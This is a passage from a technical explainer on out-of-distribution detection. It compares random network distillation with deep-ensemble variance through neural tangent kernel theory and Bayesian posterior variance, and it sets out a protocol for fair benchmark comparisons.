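The factor of two holds for an average over random starts, but a real detector has one target and one predictor, so Zanger and colleagues also compare the noise in the two scores. In the infinite-width limit, the errors of different heads are independent. Half the distillation error, averaged over K heads, then has the same distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 ensemble members, computed with divisor K. Both are distributed as v(x)/K times a chi-squared variable with K degrees of freedom.

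Networks A and B illustrate the case K = 1. Their predictions are 2.2 and 2.0, so half the squared error is 0.2²/2 = 0.02. The sample variance of the two predictions is also 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. An ensemble needs one more network than RND needs heads because the ensemble's mean has to be estimated from its members' predictions, while RND's expected error is known to be zero.

With 128 heads, the relative standard deviation of the score is √(2/128) = 12.5%, and 95% of scores fall between about 0.77 and 1.26 times the expected value. An ensemble would need 129 members to be as precise.

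In this limit, RND with many heads estimates the infinite ensemble's variance better than a small ensemble does. In the earlier example, where OOD inputs had twice the true variance of in-distribution inputs, a five-member ensemble reached an expected AUROC of 0.74. Under the same assumptions, 128 independent heads would exceed 0.999. Real networks fall short of this if their heads' errors are correlated.

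### The numerical check

Zanger and colleagues tested the result on a small artificial problem. They drew 10 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution and labelled the training inputs with a simple formula. They trained an ensemble of 512 two-layer networks to predict the labels, and a single RND predictor with 512 heads on the same inputs. As the hidden layers got wider, the average squared difference between the two scores fell steeply. The scores for individual test inputs also became more correlated and closer in scale.

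The two scores would differ somewhat at any width. With 512 members or heads, each score has a relative standard deviation of about 6%, so the two would typically differ by about 9% at a given input even if the theorem held exactly.

The experiment supports the theorem and shows that the match can appear at practical widths. But it satisfies most of the theorem's other assumptions by design, since every network had the same architecture and trained on the full dataset at each step with squared loss. Ten training points are also very easy to fit without changing the weights much. The authors call it an open question how far the result carries over to ordinary networks.

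The same theory also led to another way to replace an ensemble with a single network. For a test input x, *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) considers a regression problem in which each training input's label is its NTK value with x. In the worked example, the only label is 1.2, so the fitted function predicts 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 at x. Subtracting this from Θ(x, x) = 2 gives 1.28, the variance of an ensemble whose initialization kernel equals its NTK. Each test input has its own regression problem, and the method is meant to approximate all of them with one model.

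### Ensemble variance at ordinary width

The labels drop out of the variance only if every member has the same coefficient a. At finite width, the NTK depends on the random initialization, so a does too. Suppose two members start with outputs of exactly zero but have coefficients of 0.5 and 0.7. If the label at x₁ is 1, they predict 0.5 and 0.7 at x, with a variance of 0.01. If the label is 10, they predict 5 and 7, and the variance is 1, a hundred times as large.

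*Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) works out how much each source of randomness contributes to the ensemble variance. For wide networks with linear training, it splits this variance into three main parts.

- Output noise comes from the members' random outputs before training. It is the only part that remains at infinite width.
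- Kernel noise comes from differences between the members' NTKs, and its size depends on the labels.
- Interaction noise comes from the combination of random outputs and random kernels.

Kernel noise, interaction noise and a correlation term all shrink roughly in proportion to 1/width. This may partly explain why Kirsch saw disagreement fall as networks became wider.

RND's error follows the equation of an ensemble whose labels are all zero, and in the same formula kernel noise is zero when the labels are zero. So if the random kernel is independent of the random outputs, as Kobayashi and colleagues assume, half the distillation error has counterparts to the output noise, the interaction noise and the correlation term, but not to the kernel noise. The two scores therefore differ at finite width even before the networks learn any features.

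The missing part can affect which inputs score highly. On a two-dimensional toy problem, Kobayashi and colleagues found that output noise depended on an input's distance from the training data, while kernel noise depended on its angle to the data. An input close to the data but in an unusual direction could therefore stand out more in ensemble variance than in distillation error.

They then measured OOD detection with each noise source isolated. They kept only the kernel noise by subtracting each network's untrained output from its trained output. They kept only the output noise by starting all members from the same weights, so that the members shared a kernel, and giving each the untrained output of a different random network. The table gives the AUROC for small networks trained on digits (MNIST) and on colour photographs (CIFAR-10) with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

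| Training data | OOD data | Full variance | Output noise only | Kernel noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.924 |
| MNIST | Letters | 0.930 | 0.943 | 0.873 |
| MNIST | Japanese characters | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.962 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.557 | 0.455 | 0.554 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.791 |

Output noise alone was a better detector than the full variance on all three OOD sets for the digit networks, but it was worse for the photograph networks and fell below chance on house numbers. The label-dependent part of the variance can therefore help or hurt detection, depending on the data. These figures don't predict RND's AUROC, because isolating the output noise also removed the interaction noise.

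The result was different again for a large modern classifier. Kobayashi and colleagues trained ensembles of eight WideResNet 28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 and subtracted each network's untrained output. This removes the output noise, which is the only part of the variance that the infinite-width equivalence covers. Detection improved on most of the OOD sets, but the evidence is not strong because they used a lenient threshold, p < 0.2, to highlight improvements. Still, it suggests that the useful disagreement in such a classifier may come mainly from sources the equivalence doesn't cover.

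The width a network needs also depends on the amount of training data. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) averaged the predictions of 20 networks to measure how much of their error came from initialization. That share rose steadily as the training set grew. Networks whose kernels stayed nearly fixed did worse than the infinite-width formula predicts, and averaging removed much of the difference. A width large enough for 10 training points may therefore be far too small for 50,000.

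### Features learned from the labels

The most important assumption is that the NTK stays fixed during training. A network with a fixed kernel can only recombine the features it had at the start, not learn new ones.

Ordinary networks change their kernels during training, and the labels determine how. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) points out that at initialization, the NTK between two images doesn't depend on whether they belong to the same class. A kernel with larger values for same-class pairs would be better for classification, and training moves the kernel in that direction, fastest early on. According to *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021), Fort and colleagues found that a network's kernel can change rapidly at first, after which a fixed kernel describes the network well. But that later kernel depends on the data, so the kernel from before training,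 which the theory uses, is the wrong one.

Suppose two teams train ensembles on the same animal photographs, one to classify species and the other to tell day from night. The species networks learn to use shape and largely ignore brightness, so they may agree about a familiar animal in strange lighting but disagree about an unknown animal. The day-or-night networks may do the opposite. Both teams would get the same RND detector, because RND doesn't use the labels. If the two ensembles rank new photographs differently, RND can't match both rankings.

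In the infinite-width limit, two ensembles trained on the same inputs with different labels have the same variance at every input. A developer can therefore test how far a real ensemble is from this limit by relabeling its training inputs, for example with a coarser set of classes, and training a second ensemble on them. If the two ensembles rank OOD inputs very differently by the variance of their raw outputs, a score that ignores the labels, such as distillation error, can't stand in for both.

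RND predictors also learn features, but these features help them imitate a random network. Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, found that in networks with several outputs, each head's kernel aligns most closely with that head's own training target. In an RND predictor, those targets are random functions unrelated to the classes. Because the heads learn these features in shared hidden layers, their errors may also become correlated.

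Feature learning may also help make ordinary ensembles useful. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020) contrasts trained deep networks with NTK methods, which only recombine prescribed features. It argues that the usual explanation for the benefit of ensembling, reduced variance of individual solutions, may not hold for deep networks. If so, a theory that treats ensemble members as random variations around a common kernel solution could miss an important source of their differences.

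#### Wide networks that still learn features

A very wide network doesn't necessarily have a fixed kernel. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) describes a different way of scaling the initial weights and learning rates, called the maximal update parametrization, that lets networks keep learning features at infinite width. The variance of their untrained outputs is proportional to 1/width, so it falls to zero in the limit. The equivalence depends on those outputs staying random, because they are the source of both scores.

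*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) found that sufficiently wide networks with this scaling behave almost identically at different widths, even in their predictions for individual inputs. On a simple image task, networks of practical width had nearly the same loss curves throughout training. On ImageNet and language modelling, they behaved almost identically early in training.

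In an ensemble of such networks, the variance from random initial outputs would disappear as the width grows. An RND target with the same scaling would output almost zero everywhere, so the predictor would have little to learn. A developer could restore the signal by multiplying the target's outputs by a constant, but the distillation error would then depend on that constant, and the ensemble would have no corresponding variance.

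### Loss function and stopping time

The theorem assumes squared loss, but most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy. If a network can classify all its training examples correctly, cross-entropy keeps falling as the raw outputs grow, so no finite solution minimizes it and the exact formula for the trained network no longer applies.

The softmax creates a further difference, even if the variance of the raw outputs matches the distillation error exactly. In a two-class problem, each member's raw output can be expressed as its logit for class 1 minus its logit for class 2.

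| Members' leads for class 1 | Variance of leads | Members' probabilities | Variance of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | 1 | 0.9975 and 0.9997 | 0.000001 |
| −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.0025 |

The pair at 6 and 8 has 25 times the variance in its raw outputs but far less variance in its probabilities. The average lead depends on the labels, so the labels affect the variance of the probabilities even where they don't affect the variance of the raw outputs. The theorem matches distillation error to the variance of the raw outputs.

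In the infinite-width limit, the expected RND error is still twice the ensemble variance when training stops before convergence, provided both train for the same time at the same learning rate. This is because stopping early multiplies the correction by the same factor in an ensemble member and in an RND predictor. The ratio no longer holds if only one of them stops early. Suppose the ensemble in the worked example stops when it has made half the correction. Its variance is then 0.61 at the near input instead of 0.40, and 0.25 at x₁ instead of zero. A fully trained RND predictor has no error at x₁, and half its expected error at the near input is 0.40.

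In practice, people choose the two training times separately. They might stop training a classifier when its validation accuracy levels off, but train the RND predictor for many more passes. Weight decay also makes the two scores diverge, since it reduces the ensemble's disagreement more than the distillation error in the two-weight model.

The theorem also assumes that each training step uses the full dataset, but using mini-batches instead seems to matter less. With 1,000 training images, Kobayashi and colleagues found no significant difference between ensembles trained with full-batch and with stochastic gradient descent. Their networks' training was close to linear, so the finding may not extend to large classifiers that learn features.

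### Training data and architecture

The ensemble and the RND predictor have to be trained on the same inputs. This condition is easy to break because RND needs no labels. A developer with 1,000 labelled images and 100,000 unlabelled ones would naturally train the classifiers on the labelled images and the RND predictor on all of them. If the distant input in the worked example is among the unlabelled images, its distillation error falls to zero while the ensemble variance there stays at 0.99. Both scores are accurate, because the input is familiar but its label is still uncertain.

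Zanger and colleagues also assume a fixed dataset. They leave open what happens to the equivalence in reinforcement learning, where the data change as the agent explores. A detector trained once on a stored dataset avoids this problem, unless its owner later updates the classifiers without updating RND.

Both kernels depend on the architecture, so the ensemble members, the predictor and the target must all share the same one for the scores to match exactly. For example, if a different design for the RND networks reduced the NTK between x₁ and the near input from 1.2 to 0.6 and changed nothing else, the coefficient a would fall to 0.3 and the expected distillation error would rise from 0.80 to 1.22. The detector might still work well, but its score would no longer correspond to the variance of this ensemble. Similarly, the score of an RND detector that receives features from a frozen encoder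 corresponds to the variance of an ensemble of networks trained on those features, not an ensemble of complete classifiers.

The scale of the starting weights also affects the scores. Young shows that in a linear model with more weights than training examples, ensemble disagreement is the initial randomness that training doesn't change, so doubling all the starting weights quadruples the variance at every input. If two pieces of code use different default initializations, the ratio between the scores won't be two. The ranking of inputs would stay the same in a linear model, but in a deep network, changing the relative scale of weights and biases can alter the shape of the kernels and therefore the ranking.

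An exact match would also reproduce the ensemble's weaknesses. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that process graphs by combining information from neighbouring nodes. Separately initialized members converged to very similar predictions, even under covariate shift, where errors grew and the ensemble improved the negative log-likelihood by less than 3%. An experiment on a chain of 100 nodes linked this lack of disagreement to the smoothing of information between neighbours. An RND predictor and target with the same graph layers would smooth their outputs in the same way, so their error might also be too small. For such networks, giving RND a different architecture may be better, even though its score would no longer match the ensemble's.

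## Relating both scores to a Bayesian posterior variance

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the functions that might have produced the labels. The training data narrow the prior to a posterior, and the posterior variance at an input measures how much the remaining functions' outputs vary there.

The posterior variance has an exact formula when the prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Let k be the covariance of the prior, and suppose the only training input x₁ has a noise-free label y. The posterior at x then has

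- mean k(x, x₁)·y / k(x₁, x₁)
- variance k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / k(x₁, x₁).

An untrained network of infinite width is a draw from a Gaussian process whose covariance is the initialization kernel κ. In the worked example of the previous section, κ is 1 for an input with itself and 0.8 between x₁ and the near input. The posterior variance at the near input is therefore 1 − 0.8²/1 = 0.36, and it does not depend on the label. Label noise raises this variance because the noise variance adds to the denominator. With a noise variance of 0.25, the posterior variance is 1 − 0.8²/1.25 ≈ 0.49.

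A stated prior and the data determine the posterior variance through the rules of probability, whereas ensemble variance also depends on how gradient descent works. If the prior is right, the posterior variance is the expected squared error of the best possible prediction. Zanger and colleagues note that many regard Bayesian inference as the theoretical gold standard for uncertainty, but that it is usually intractable for neural networks. An easily computed score with a known relation to the posterior variance would avoid that computation.

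### Why ensemble variance is not a posterior variance

In the worked example, Bayesian inference predicts 0.8 times the label at the near input. Gradient descent uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK) instead, and its coefficient a is 0.6. For any coefficient, the ensemble variance at the near input is

1 + a² − 1.6a = 0.36 + (a − 0.8)².

This variance is smallest at a = 0.8, where it equals the posterior variance. At a = 0.6 it is 0.40. At the distant input both coefficients are 0.1, so both variances are 0.99.

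He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain where the mismatch comes from. The last layer's weights contribute κ to the NTK, Θ, and the earlier layers' weights contribute Θ − κ. Training changes the weights in every layer, but the random starting function has only the covariance κ, so it lacks the variance that would correspond to the earlier layers.

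Lee and colleagues observed that a trained ensemble of infinitely wide networks cannot be interpreted as a Bayesian posterior unless the two kernels are multiples of each other. The two-weight model used earlier meets this condition because, without hidden layers, both kernels are inner products of the inputs. Its ensemble variance of 1 at (2, 1) is therefore an exact posterior variance. A deep network also meets the condition if training changes only its last layer. In the worked example, the coefficient then becomes 0.8 and the ensemble variance 0.36. However, the hidden layers stay random instead of adapting to the data.

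Some researchers, including Wilson and Izmailov, still describe deep ensembles as approximate Bayesian inference. The worked example is compatible with that description, since 0.40 is close to 0.36. It rules out only the claim that the two variances would become equal with enough members and width.

### A lower bound on distillation error

Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation by Fitting Prior Networks*, related distillation error to a posterior variance without using the NTK. They treat the frozen target as a function drawn from a prior. The predictor sees the target's outputs only on the training inputs, so guessing them elsewhere is an ordinary inference problem. The best guess in expected squared error is the posterior mean, and its expected squared error is the posterior variance. Any other predictor does worse by the amount it differs from the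 posterior mean:

expected distillation error = posterior variance + expected squared gap between predictor and posterior mean.

The gap term can't be negative, so the expected error is never below the posterior variance under the target's prior.

The worked example confirms the equation. If the target g outputs g(x₁) at the training input, the posterior mean at the near input is 0.8·g(x₁). A predictor that starts as u₀ outputs u₀(x) − 0.6·u₀(x₁) + 0.6·g(x₁) after training. The gap between them has two independent parts.

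- The part of the predictor's random start that training doesn't remove, u₀(x) − 0.6·u₀(x₁), has variance 0.40.
- The difference between the coefficients, 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, multiplies g(x₁) and has variance 0.04.

The expected squared gap is therefore 0.44. Adding the posterior variance of 0.36 gives 0.80, the expected distillation error found earlier.

Most of the excess over the posterior variance comes from the predictor's random initialization. A developer could remove that part by subtracting the predictor's initial output throughout training and testing. The expected error would then fall to 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, which equals the ensemble variance rather than twice that variance. If the developer also trained only the last layer, both coefficients would be 0.8 and the expected error would be exactly 0.36.

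#### What the bound assumes

The bound holds for a predictor of any width or architecture, trained with any loss for any length of time. In this respect it is much more general than the equivalence with ensemble variance. But it holds only if the predictor has no information about the target beyond what it gets from training. Starting the predictor as an exact copy of the target breaks this condition, as does saving several versions of the predictor and keeping the one with the smallest error on the test inputs.

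The Gaussian-process prior is needed to make the posterior variance the same for every target. The outputs of a finite-width target are not exactly Gaussian, so its posterior variance can depend on the values it takes at the training inputs. In that case, the bound holds for the posterior variance averaged over those values.

The bound also applies to the average over random targets, so a single detector's score can fall below the posterior variance. With networks A and B from the previous section as predictor and target, the squared error at the near input was 0.2² = 0.04, a ninth of the posterior variance of 0.36. In the infinite-width limit, the score in this example falls below 0.36 about half the time with a single head, 23% of the time with four independent heads, and 0.3% of the time with 32. Ciosek and colleagues allow for this noise by adding a margin that grows with the spread of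 the errors across random targets.

#### Why a safe score can be useless

Ciosek and colleagues call such a score conservative. If a system acts only when its uncertainty is low, a score that is too high causes a false alarm, which usually does less harm than a missed alarm.

An untrained predictor is conservative too. In the worked example its expected error is 1 + 1 = 2 at every input, which is above the posterior variance, but its AUROC is 0.5. A trained predictor can also satisfy the bound and still rank some inputs wrongly. Suppose optimization has gone badly at a rare but familiar input, where the posterior variance is 0.05 and the expected squared gap is 1.5. That input's expected score of 1.55 would exceed the 1.4 of an unfamiliar input with a posterior variance of 0.9 and a gap of 0.5, so the detector would rank the two in the wrong order even though the bound holds for both.

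A second result by Ciosek and colleagues, called concentration, rules out this failure in the limit of unlimited data. If training keeps fitting the targets as the dataset grows, and the networks are bounded and can't change arbitrarily fast between nearby inputs, the score tends to zero. This result can apply only where the training distribution supplies data, and it doesn't establish whether a finite dataset of, say, 10,000 images is enough. In practice, developers can check the scores of held-out in-distribution inputs instead.

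### Changing the ensemble members

He et al. make ensemble variance an exact posterior variance by adding the missing randomness to each member. Each member's prediction becomes f(x) + δ(x), where f is an ordinary network and δ is a random function that stays fixed during training. They construct δ in three steps.

1. Draw a second set of random weights, using the same initialization scheme as for f.
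2. Set the last layer of this second set to zero.
3. At each input, multiply the gradient of f with respect to each weight, taken at its starting weights, by the corresponding random number, and add up the products.

For a network with one hidden unit, w₂·tanh(w₁x), the gradient with respect to w₁ is w₂x(1 − tanh²(w₁x)). With w₁ and w₂ fixed at their starting values, δ is this function multiplied by one random number.

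In the infinite-width limit, δ has covariance Θ − κ and is independent of the starting function f₀. The sum f₀ + δ therefore has covariance κ + (Θ − κ) = Θ. Since δ doesn't depend on the trainable weights, the member still trains according to Θ. The prior and the training process now share one kernel, and the ensemble variance at the near input is

Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, x₁)² / Θ(x₁, x₁) = 2 − 1.2²/2 = 2 − 0.72 = 1.28.

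Member A started at 0.5 at x₁ and 0.7 at x, and ended at 2.2 at x when the label was 3. If its δ is 0.3 at x₁ and 0.9 at x, it starts at 0.8 and 1.6 instead. Training then has to raise it by 2.2 at x₁, which raises it by 1.32 at x, to 2.92. Across members, the part of δ that training doesn't cancel has variance 1 + 0.36 − 0.48 = 0.88, which accounts for the increase from 0.40 to 1.28.

The average prediction doesn't change, because δ has mean zero. He et al. prove that in this limit the modified ensemble's variance is at least that of an ordinary ensemble, which is at least the posterior variance under κ. The worked values 1.28, 0.40 and 0.36 follow this order. When labels are noisy, they also add random noise to each member's labels and penalise movement away from its starting weights.

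They describe the extra cost over an ordinary ensemble as negligible, but NeurIPS's meta-review (2020) of the paper lists high computational overhead as its drawback. Each prediction needs a gradient product at the starting weights as well as a normal forward pass, so a developer with a tight time limit should measure the cost on the actual network.

#### Results of the modified ensembles

On a one-dimensional regression problem with 20 training points in two clusters, the variance of the modified ensembles matched the exact posterior variance under Θ. Ordinary ensembles were more confident and, in this case, overconfident away from the data. He et al. then trained on the first 700,000 records of a 2008 flight-delay dataset and tested on later flights. The modified ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones under little shift, but better as the shift grew.

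They also gave ten-member ensembles the mixed test of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, which counts every prediction on a letter as an error. Among predictions with confidence above 0.6, the modified ensembles had an error rate more than 15% lower than the ordinary ensembles, but they made about 0.2% more errors on the digits alone. The two kinds of ensemble showed no clear difference when they used convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a mix of CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers.

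Like the original test, these tests measured total uncertainty, not variance alone. He et al. trained the classifiers by regression on targets of 0 or 1 for each class. Because training can't shrink δ, they also had to tune the size of the targets relative to the random functions. Changing this scale could improve performance on familiar data while worsening it on OOD data, or the reverse.

### Changing the RND target

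Zanger and colleagues apply the same idea to random network distillation in a method they call Bayesian RND. They replace the usual random target with the function that He and colleagues add to an ensemble member. This function multiplies the predictor's gradients at initialization by independent random weights, with the last-layer terms set to zero.

The target now has covariance Θ − κ, and the predictor's starting function has covariance κ. The error before training is the difference between them, so it has covariance Θ. Training reduces this error according to the same kernel, so the expected squared error at the near input is again 2 − 0.72 = 1.28. This result doesn't need to be halved, because the predictor and target each contribute part of a single prior rather than a full copy of it.

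Suppose network A is the predictor and the target outputs 0.3 at x₁ and 0.9 at x. To match the target at x₁, the predictor's output there must fall by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.3. Its output at x falls by 0.12, from 0.7 to 0.58, so its final error at x is 0.58 − 0.9 = −0.32.

An implementation has to keep a frozen copy of the predictor's starting weights and take the gradients there, because taking them at the current weights would change the target at every training step. With several heads, computing the target requires multiplying the gradients of all heads by one random weight vector. Libraries such as JAX can compute this product without storing each head's gradient separately.

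In the small numerical check described earlier, the errors of Bayesian RND also approached the variance of the modified ensemble as the networks got wider. This supports the algebra but doesn't test out-of-distribution detection. The two quantities match exactly only under the same conditions that make ordinary RND equivalent to ordinary ensembles.

#### Drawing samples from the posterior

For an infinitely wide network, the error of each Bayesian RND head has the same distribution as a posterior function minus the posterior mean. One can therefore generate posterior samples without training a network for each sample.

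1. Estimate the posterior mean with a model trained on the labels.
2. Train a Bayesian RND model with K heads on the same inputs.
3. Pick one head at random.
4. Add that head's signed error, not its square, to the estimated mean.

In the worked example with a label of 3, the posterior mean at the near input is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Adding the error of the head above, −0.32, gives a sample of 1.48. Using the same head at every input gives one consistent function, because the errors also have the correct covariance between inputs. A model with K heads provides at most K independent samples.

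If the mean model is a single ordinary network, it adds whatever training leaves of its own random initialization, which has variance 0.40 at the near input and shifts all the samples together. The average of a large ordinary ensemble avoids this, as does a single network with its starting output subtracted. A detector that only ranks inputs doesn't need the samples or the mean model, since it can use the average squared error of the heads.

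### Whether a posterior variance makes a better detector

The same network and training point give two exact posterior variances, 0.36 and 1.28, because each variance comes from a different prior. The first prior is the distribution of functions that untrained networks compute. The second adds the variation associated with the earlier layers' gradients. An ordinary ensemble starts from the first prior but updates it with the second prior's kernel, which gives a variance of 0.40. The mathematics does not determine which prior better describes photographs or house prices.

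| Score | Near input | Distant input |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior variance under κ | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Expected distillation error | 0.80 | 1.98 |
| Posterior variance under Θ (both modified methods) | 1.28 | 1.98 |

All four scores rank the distant input higher, but the modifications reduce the contrast. The distant input has about 2.5 times the near input's variance in an ordinary ensemble and 1.5 times in a modified one. If outputs at the two inputs are independent and Gaussian, five ordinary members rank the inputs correctly with probability 0.80, and five modified members with probability 0.66. Other kernels could favor the modified ensemble, but this example shows that an exact posterior variance need not be the better detector.

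D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use a thought experiment to show that Bayesian inference can be correct while the posterior variance contains no information about where the training data were. Suppose the prior allows only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out one of them, the posterior variance is zero everywhere, including at inputs unlike anything in training.

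The squared exponential kernel, exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between two inputs and l is a chosen length, works much better. The prior variance is 1 everywhere, and each training point reduces it only nearby. With one training point and l = 1, the posterior variance is 0.63 at distance 1 and above 0.999 at distance 3. D'Angelo and Henning relate this reduction to an estimate of the training data's density, which is close to what an OOD detector needs. They warn that the estimate probably becomes much worse for inputs with many dimensions, such as images.

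Common network architectures don't have such a kernel. D'Angelo and Henning found that in networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the prior variance changes across the input space and the kernel doesn't reduce to a distance. A ReLU network without biases is an extreme case, because multiplying its input by ten multiplies its output by ten. One labelled image therefore also fixes the output for a copy with ten times the pixel values, and the posterior variance there is zero. The variance is also zero for an all-zero input, even before training. After the normalization that RND needs, that input is the average of the training images, which may not look like any of them. Bayesian RND also fails to flag these inputs if its predictor has this architecture.

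In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) used exact inference for an infinitely wide ReLU network that distinguished two MNIST digits. The most uncertain digit image in the test set had much higher posterior variance than the least uncertain image of clothing. This shows that the two groups overlap, but not that detection was poor overall. They also sampled from the posterior of finite-width networks and found behaviour consistent with the infinite-width case, so the problem is not limited to infinitely wide networks.

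A prior that suits the task better can make detection worse. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with a squared exponential kernel and with a periodic one. The periodic kernel had about half the average test error, 0.014 against 0.029, though with wide error bars. But its uncertainty stayed low far from the training data, because a periodic kernel implies that the pattern continues. If the pattern does continue, the predictions there are right, but the score still fails to flag the inputs as out of distribution.

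D'Angelo and Henning propose testing a score by generating inputs that score low and checking whether they resemble the training data, whereas the usual benchmarks check that a few OOD datasets score high. For a Bayesian RND detector trained on digits, a developer could start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to lower the distillation error. If this produces a low-scoring image that looks nothing like a digit, the detector fails to recognize that image as OOD, whichever posterior its score matches.

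## Designing a fair comparison

The theory of infinitely wide networks can't be used to determine which score detects OOD inputs better in ordinary networks. Someone choosing between ensemble variance and distillation error has to run a test or judge a published one. The protocol below can be used for either task.

1. Train both detectors on the same inputs, with the same architecture and preprocessing.
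2. Choose several OOD test sets before computing any scores, some close to the training data and some far from it.
3. Choose every setting using data that the final test doesn't contain.
4. Repeat the training with at least five sets of random seeds.
5. Compare how the scores rank inputs, not their raw values.
6. Include the entropy of a single network and a distance in feature space as baselines.
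7. Match the computing cost, or at least report it.
8. Work out how many alarms would be correct at the threshold used in deployment.

### What the two detectors should share

If the ensemble receives raw images while RND receives features from an encoder pretrained on a million photographs, any advantage for RND may come from the encoder. A fair test gives both detectors the raw images, or trains small ensemble members on the same features. Pretraining can also expose the encoder to the OOD classes. For example, ImageNet includes the classes in Tiny ImageNet, a common OOD set for CIFAR-10 classifiers, so an encoder trained on all of ImageNet has been trained on those classes.

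In the main comparison, RND should train only on the labelled images. Its ability to use unlabelled images is an advantage in practice, but it should be tested in a separate experiment.

The architectures should match except in the last layer, where a classifier has one output per class and the RND networks have K heads. If the goal is to choose a product rather than test the theory, each method can use whatever architecture suits it within the same budget.

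### Choosing the OOD sets

For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, *OpenOOD v1.5* uses CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near out-of-distribution sets, since they also show specific objects. Its four far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger image collection, so a detector can't tell them apart by camera or file format and has to use the content.

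Some images in OOD test sets show known classes, so a detector is right to give them low scores. The benchmark therefore excludes 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR and 1,305 of the scenes. It also leaves out two popular OOD sets of resized images, because obvious artifacts made detection trivial. RND on raw pixels might easily pick up such artifacts. One check is to resize and compress some in-distribution images in the same way as the OOD set. If their scores rise to the level of the OOD scores, the detector is responding to the processing.

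The benchmark groups its ImageNet OOD sets into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them, because ImageNet's thousand classes leave no obvious line between the two. Most of those detectors use a trained classifier, so a set that is hard for them may be easy for RND, or the reverse. Results for each set are therefore more informative than an average over the "near" group.

### Tuning without the test sets

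In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) pointed out that the outliers used in training may differ from those a detector encounters in use. They proposed a test with three datasets, so that a detector is tested on outliers unlike those used to fit it. *OpenOOD v1.5* likewise tunes detectors on OOD images whose classes don't appear in the test, whereas several earlier papers tuned them on the test images themselves.

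Even a separate tuning set can influence the outcome. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned the same detectors on different OOD sets and found that their ranking could change. They propose using the training classes instead:

1. Pick a few classes at random and train a network on the others.
2. Treat the omitted classes as OOD data and measure how well each setting detects them.
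3. Repeat with other random choices and keep the setting with the best average result.
4. Use that setting with the original network, which was trained on all the classes.

For CIFAR-10, they omitted between one and five classes, choosing the classes at random ten times for each number. The benefit of tuning on omitted classes rather than random noise depended on how many settings a detector had. One detector with three settings reached an AUROC of 0.718 on CIFAR-100 images when tuned on noise and 0.862 when tuned on omitted classes. A nearest-neighbour detector with one setting reached 0.896 either way.

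RND has several settings, including the number of heads, the size of the predictor and the training time, so careless tuning could hurt its results more than an ensemble's. Tuning RND carefully while leaving the ensemble at its default settings could also give RND an unfair advantage. A fair comparison requires trying the same number of configurations for each method. Omitting classes from training works for both methods, but ten random choices of classes require 50 training runs for a five-member ensemble and only ten for RND.

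The choice between variance, mutual information and predictive entropy as the ensemble's score is also a setting that can be tuned. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019), an ensemble's total uncertainty sometimes detected OOD inputs better than its disagreement did. Reporting whichever measure did best on the test sets therefore tunes the ensemble on them. A fair comparison should fix one measure before testing and report the others separately.

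### Variation between seeds

Networks with the same accuracy can differ greatly as OOD detectors. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five DenseNet121 classifiers on ImageNet with different random seeds, and all five had accuracies between 74.25% and 74.46%. The table compares two detectors, energy and RankFeat, on these networks, with scenes from the SUN dataset as OOD images. RankFeat removes the dominant component of a network's internal features before computing a score. The figures are FPR95 in the reversed definition, which is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

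| Network | Energy | RankFeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9% | 75.5% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 34.7% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 50.1% |
| 4 | 56.9% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 56.8% | 44.5% |
| Average | 56.1% | 54.9% |

RankFeat beat energy by 19 percentage points on network 2 but lost by 18 on network 1, so a researcher who had trained only one network could have reported a large difference in either direction. Over all five networks, RankFeat is ahead by 1.3 points on average, but the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so these results don't show which detector is better.

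A larger test set wouldn't show how much the result would change with another seed. Resampling 10,000 test images can give a very narrow confidence interval, but that interval applies only to the one network tested.

The amount of variation depends on the detector and the data. The energy score varied by less than five points on SUN, but its FPR95 on house numbers had a standard deviation of 11 points across seeds for wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Fang and colleagues didn't test ensemble variance or RND, so anyone comparing the two has to measure their variation directly.

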